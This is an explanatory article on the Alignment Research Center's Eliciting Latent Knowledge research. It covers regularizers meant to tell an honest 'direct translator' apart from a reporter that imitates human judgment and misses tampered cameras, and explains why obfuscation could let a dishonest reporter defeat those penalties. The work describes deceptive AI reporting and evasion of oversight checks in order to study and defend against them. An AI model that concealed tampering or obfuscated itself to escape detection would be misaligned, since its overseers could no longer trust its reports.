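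This makes the counterexample less serious. A reporter that answers well in training and then fails on harder cases is probably imitating human judgment in some way, so it will tend to say that everything looks fine. If one reporter describes a theft that no human would have noticed, Christiano and colleagues would trust the warning even if every other reporter contradicted it. A memorizing reporter would add no protection, but it would not stop developers from acting on an honest reporter's warning. Developers could therefore try the specificity penalty without knowing whether their predictor is complex enough for it to work.

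The approach still needs at least one reporter to notice the problem. It also fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or differing from the others, because a warning would then no longer be evidence of tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought the combined methods might plausibly work when translating between an AI's concepts and human ones is straightforward. They expected the methods would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or optimization.

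## The second counterexample: penalizing reporters that are easy to adapt

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new approaches to ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. Two entries tried to repair the specificity penalty. They would penalize a reporter for working with many predictors, and also for being easy to turn into a reporter that does. (ARC's summary of the results does not name their authors.)

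The plain memorizing reporter does badly under this rule, because deleting its check on the predictor leaves an ordinary human simulator, which works with many predictors. The direct translator has no such check to delete, so adapting it to a different predictor means rewriting its dictionary.

ARC gives no formula for the repaired penalty, but one way to write it is to replace log₂ *K* with the reporter's adaptability. Adaptability is the largest value of log₂ *K* that any edit of up to *k* bits can produce, where *K* is again the number of predictors that a reporter fits.

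The repair matters most when the predictor is short. In the earlier example with a 500-bit predictor and a weight of 20 on specificity, the direct translator lost only to the memorizing reporter, whose total was 1,500. Suppose the edit budget is 100 bits and deleting the check takes 20 bits. The memorizing reporter's adaptability is then 500, the same as the human simulator's, and its total rises to 1,500 + 20 × 500 = 11,500. The direct translator now wins because its total is still 10,000.

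The edit budget has to be smaller than the human simulator's 1,000 bits. If it were larger, an edit could replace any reporter, even the honest one, with a human simulator.

### Obfuscating the memorizing reporter

ARC's counterexample is a memorizing reporter whose check is hard to remove. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are hard to extract or reuse. In the rewritten reporter, the check and the human simulation no longer sit in separate parts, so there is no short edit that deletes one and keeps the other. ARC argues that adapting this reporter to other predictors would be just as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. (The announcement has "other reporters" at this point, evidently a slip for "other predictors".)

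Obfuscation makes a program longer and slower. But if human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, there is room for some overhead, and the obfuscated reporter can still be the simpler and faster of the two. Suppose it is three times as long as the plain memorizing reporter:

| Reporter | Its own length | Adaptability | Total, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 500 | 11,000 |
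| Memorizing reporter | 1,500 | 500 | 11,500 |
| Obfuscated memorizing reporter | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

If obfuscation made the reporter ten times as long instead, its total would be 15,000 and the translator would have the lower total. But the translator can grow with the size of the objects it has to recognize, and once it reaches 100,000 bits, the obfuscated reporter has the lower total again. Developers can't fix this by raising the weight, because the obfuscated reporter's adaptability is zero.

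ARC gave the same reply to a larger family of contest entries, which proposed checking the reporter for signs of a human simulator. One idea was to train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. Another was to measure how far one has to perturb the reporter before it predicts human behavior well. Both assume that a human simulator is easier to build when starting from a reporter that contains one, but an obfuscated reporter might not help at all.

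### How much obfuscation the argument needs

ARC gives indistinguishability obfuscation as an extreme example. This kind of obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behavior. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which one the obfuscator started from. ARC wrote in 2022 that experts widely considered such obfuscation plausible, and that it would make the reporter impossible to adapt "except by using it as a black box".

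That wording is closer to a stronger standard. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* calls an obfuscator virtual black-box secure if an attacker can learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't learn by running the program on various inputs and observing the outputs. Cryptographers have known since 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Indistinguishability guarantees only that the rewritten code reveals no more than the rewritten code of any equivalent program of the same size. The protection this gives a particular memorizing reporter depends on whether some equivalent program hides its human simulator well.

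A reporter that uses the predictor as a black box can also be adapted to a different one. A short wrapper could convert the other predictor's forecast footage into the format the reporter expects and pass it on. To resist this, the reporter would have to check the latent state closely enough to reject a fake one.

The theory of indistinguishability obfuscation is well ahead of the practice. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier describes a construction whose assumptions "make real-world sense", and calls it an amazing theoretical result, though with somewhat ugly proofs. In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered a $10,000 bounty for breaking an implementation they had built. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (2025) describes how its author broke the implementation within three months.

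Obfuscation can also take a very long time and produce enormous programs. When ARC published its results, a reader objected that an obfuscated human simulator would hardly be simpler than a direct translator, citing a 2017 benchmark in which obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC replied that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible at all, it is possible with a constant-factor overhead that depends only on the desired level of security. The gap between human simulation and direct translation can be arbitrarily large, so it can outweigh any constant overhead. This reply is sound under ARC's worst-case standard, but it gives no reason to expect such a large gap in a real system.

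ARC also thinks that much simpler obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals. A cryptographic scheme has to withstand any efficient attack, whereas the reporter only has to withstand the search for edits that developers run during training. ARC's intuition is that people already struggle to understand the weights of ordinary neural networks, and that training a network to be incomprehensible could quickly make this much worse. ARC uses cryptography mainly to show that the obfuscator wins in the limit.

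### Whether training would produce an obfuscated reporter

The counterexample shows that a dishonest reporter can have the lowest total penalty, but not that gradient descent would find that reporter. A working obfuscation scheme is intricate, and nothing in ordinary training obviously leads to one.

There is also reason to expect that further training could undo obfuscation that training produced. The activations in one layer of a network are useful only if later layers can process them, so another network trained in the same way should be able to learn to use them too. ARC accepted this when the reader raised it, and said that its own work often relies on a similar assumption. But the repaired penalty needs the stronger assumption that recovering a human simulator from the obfuscated reporter is easier than turning a direct translator into one. Otherwise the penalty can't distinguish the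 obfuscated reporter from the direct translator. A second network might learn to use the obfuscated reporter's activations and still need as much training as it would to learn human simulation from scratch.

The penalty also encourages obfuscation, because training rewards any change that makes the check harder to remove and the reporter therefore harder to adapt. Developers could respond with a stronger search for edits, but training would then optimize the reporter against that search too, as it could against the original penalty's search for alternative predictors.

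### When an honest reporter is easy to adapt

The repair also assumes that the honest reporter is hard to adapt, which may not be true. Suppose two predictors trained separately represent diamonds, cameras and robbers in similar ways. A simple mapping between their latent states might then allow an honest reporter built for the first predictor to work with the second. If developers measured adaptability by how little training a reporter needs to work with a new predictor, they would penalize the honest reporter too.

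Counting bits reduces this problem, because the mapping carries information about the new predictor. A linear map between two latent states of 1,000 numbers each has a million entries to fit to the second predictor, and a third predictor needs another map. But deleting the memorizing reporter's check is a single edit that makes the reporter work with many predictors. The two contest entries were aimed at edits of this kind. They would penalize a reporter if one new version of it worked with many predictors.

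The distinction becomes less clear if a short program can fit the maps automatically. Combining a direct translator with that program would produce a single reporter that works honestly with many predictors, so the penalty would apply to it. Such a program would also be most of a solution to ELK. Experiments that move a truth probe (a small classifier that reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true) between language models could show how much fitting an honest reader needs. But they would not test ARC's regularizer, whose success also depends on how easily a dishonest reader adapts and how training responds to the penalty.

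Another family of contest entries relied on honest reporters being easy to adapt. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation might be the simplest way to answer questions. Training would then penalize only the difference between each reporter and the next, in the hope that updating an honest reporter would always require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator.

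ARC's counterexample to these proposals involves a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different model of the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that reasons about gliders might start to reason about individual cells as well, at first giving the new model very little weight in its forecasts. The forecasts change gradually, but the honest reporter suddenly needs a way to translate the new model into human terms, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The ease of adapting an honest reporter therefore depends on how similar the predictors are, which causes problems for the specificity penalty when they are similar and for the series of reporters when they are not.

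### Asking why a reporter is consistent

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about a different approach, which looks at why a reporter is consistent with its own predictor instead of how many other predictors it works with. For example, a human expects a dropped object to fall, and both reporters give answers that agree with this. The direct translator's answers agree because it exposes some structure inside the predictor that corresponds to falling, while the human simulator's agree largely because it searches for a story that fits both the footage and human expectations.

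A "reason" here is roughly a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking the results. There is often a much shorter reason. For example, suppose a human expects a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. If one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another represents it at 11, a large enough weight between them explains why the answers are consistent, without running the entire model.

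Training would then search for both a reporter and a reason why it is consistent, and the regularizer would apply to the reason. In the simplest version, the regularizer would reward short reasons. The hope is that the direct translator's consistency follows from local facts about the predictor, while any explanation of the human simulator's consistency has to include the footage and what a human would infer from it. In a second version, the regularizer would reward reasons that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter, though Christiano and colleagues did not know how to define this.

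They also describe a more philosophical version, based on the hypothesis *H* that the human and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. Let *E* be the reason that training finds. One compares how probable *E* is under *H* with how probable it is for a random reporter:

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | random reporter).

If this ratio is large enough to outweigh the low prior probability of *H*, the reporter is probably honest. The consistency of a human simulator's answers should be weak evidence for *H*. The simulator searches for settings of the human's variables that satisfy human expectations, so its answers would be consistent whether or not they matched the predictor's concepts.

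Scrambling a reporter makes it harder to adapt, but probably also makes its consistency harder to explain, so a penalty on long reasons could count against the scrambled reporter. The honest reporter could still lose if the predictor is so messy that even a true correspondence has no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues called this approach vague and said they had no good answer to what reasons are.

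### From reasons to mechanistic explanations

ARC later looked for such an answer in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which applies the idea to the predictor itself. A forecast that the diamond will stay in the vault is a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly moves. One explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, and reality has these regularities. But the trained weights alone determine what the predictor does, so there should also be an explanation that refers only to them. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for the explanation that holds in ordinary cases and flags a new case if the same forecast arises in some other way, as it might when someone has tampered with the cameras. This does not require a reporter that answers in human language.

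The method needs a mathematical account of what counts as an explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on heuristic mathematical reasoning, is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) attempt to provide one. Mark Xu discussed this attempt in an interview by Filan (2023), along with the problem of connecting mechanistic anomalies to bad behavior. ARC also returned to obfuscation, and its index of posts lists *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper on a formal notion of backdoors in machine learning models. Another entry describes ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since first interning there in 2022.

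Finding explanations remains the main difficulty. For instance, a search has to decide when to accept many separate facts and when to look for a common cause. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which considers several such difficulties, gives a reason for optimism by comparing the search to ordinary training. A network doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so training has to find the underlying theory, which one might have doubted it could do.

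Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations for how networks behave in training, use them to predict the networks' behavior elsewhere, and define a better loss function from those predictions. The plan depends on all computational phenomena having good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and on those explanations being not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

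The 2021 idea reappears in a footnote to that post. Christiano still believes that explanations would help define loss functions in terms of what causes a regularity, which is close to rewarding a reporter for being consistent for the right reason. ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck.
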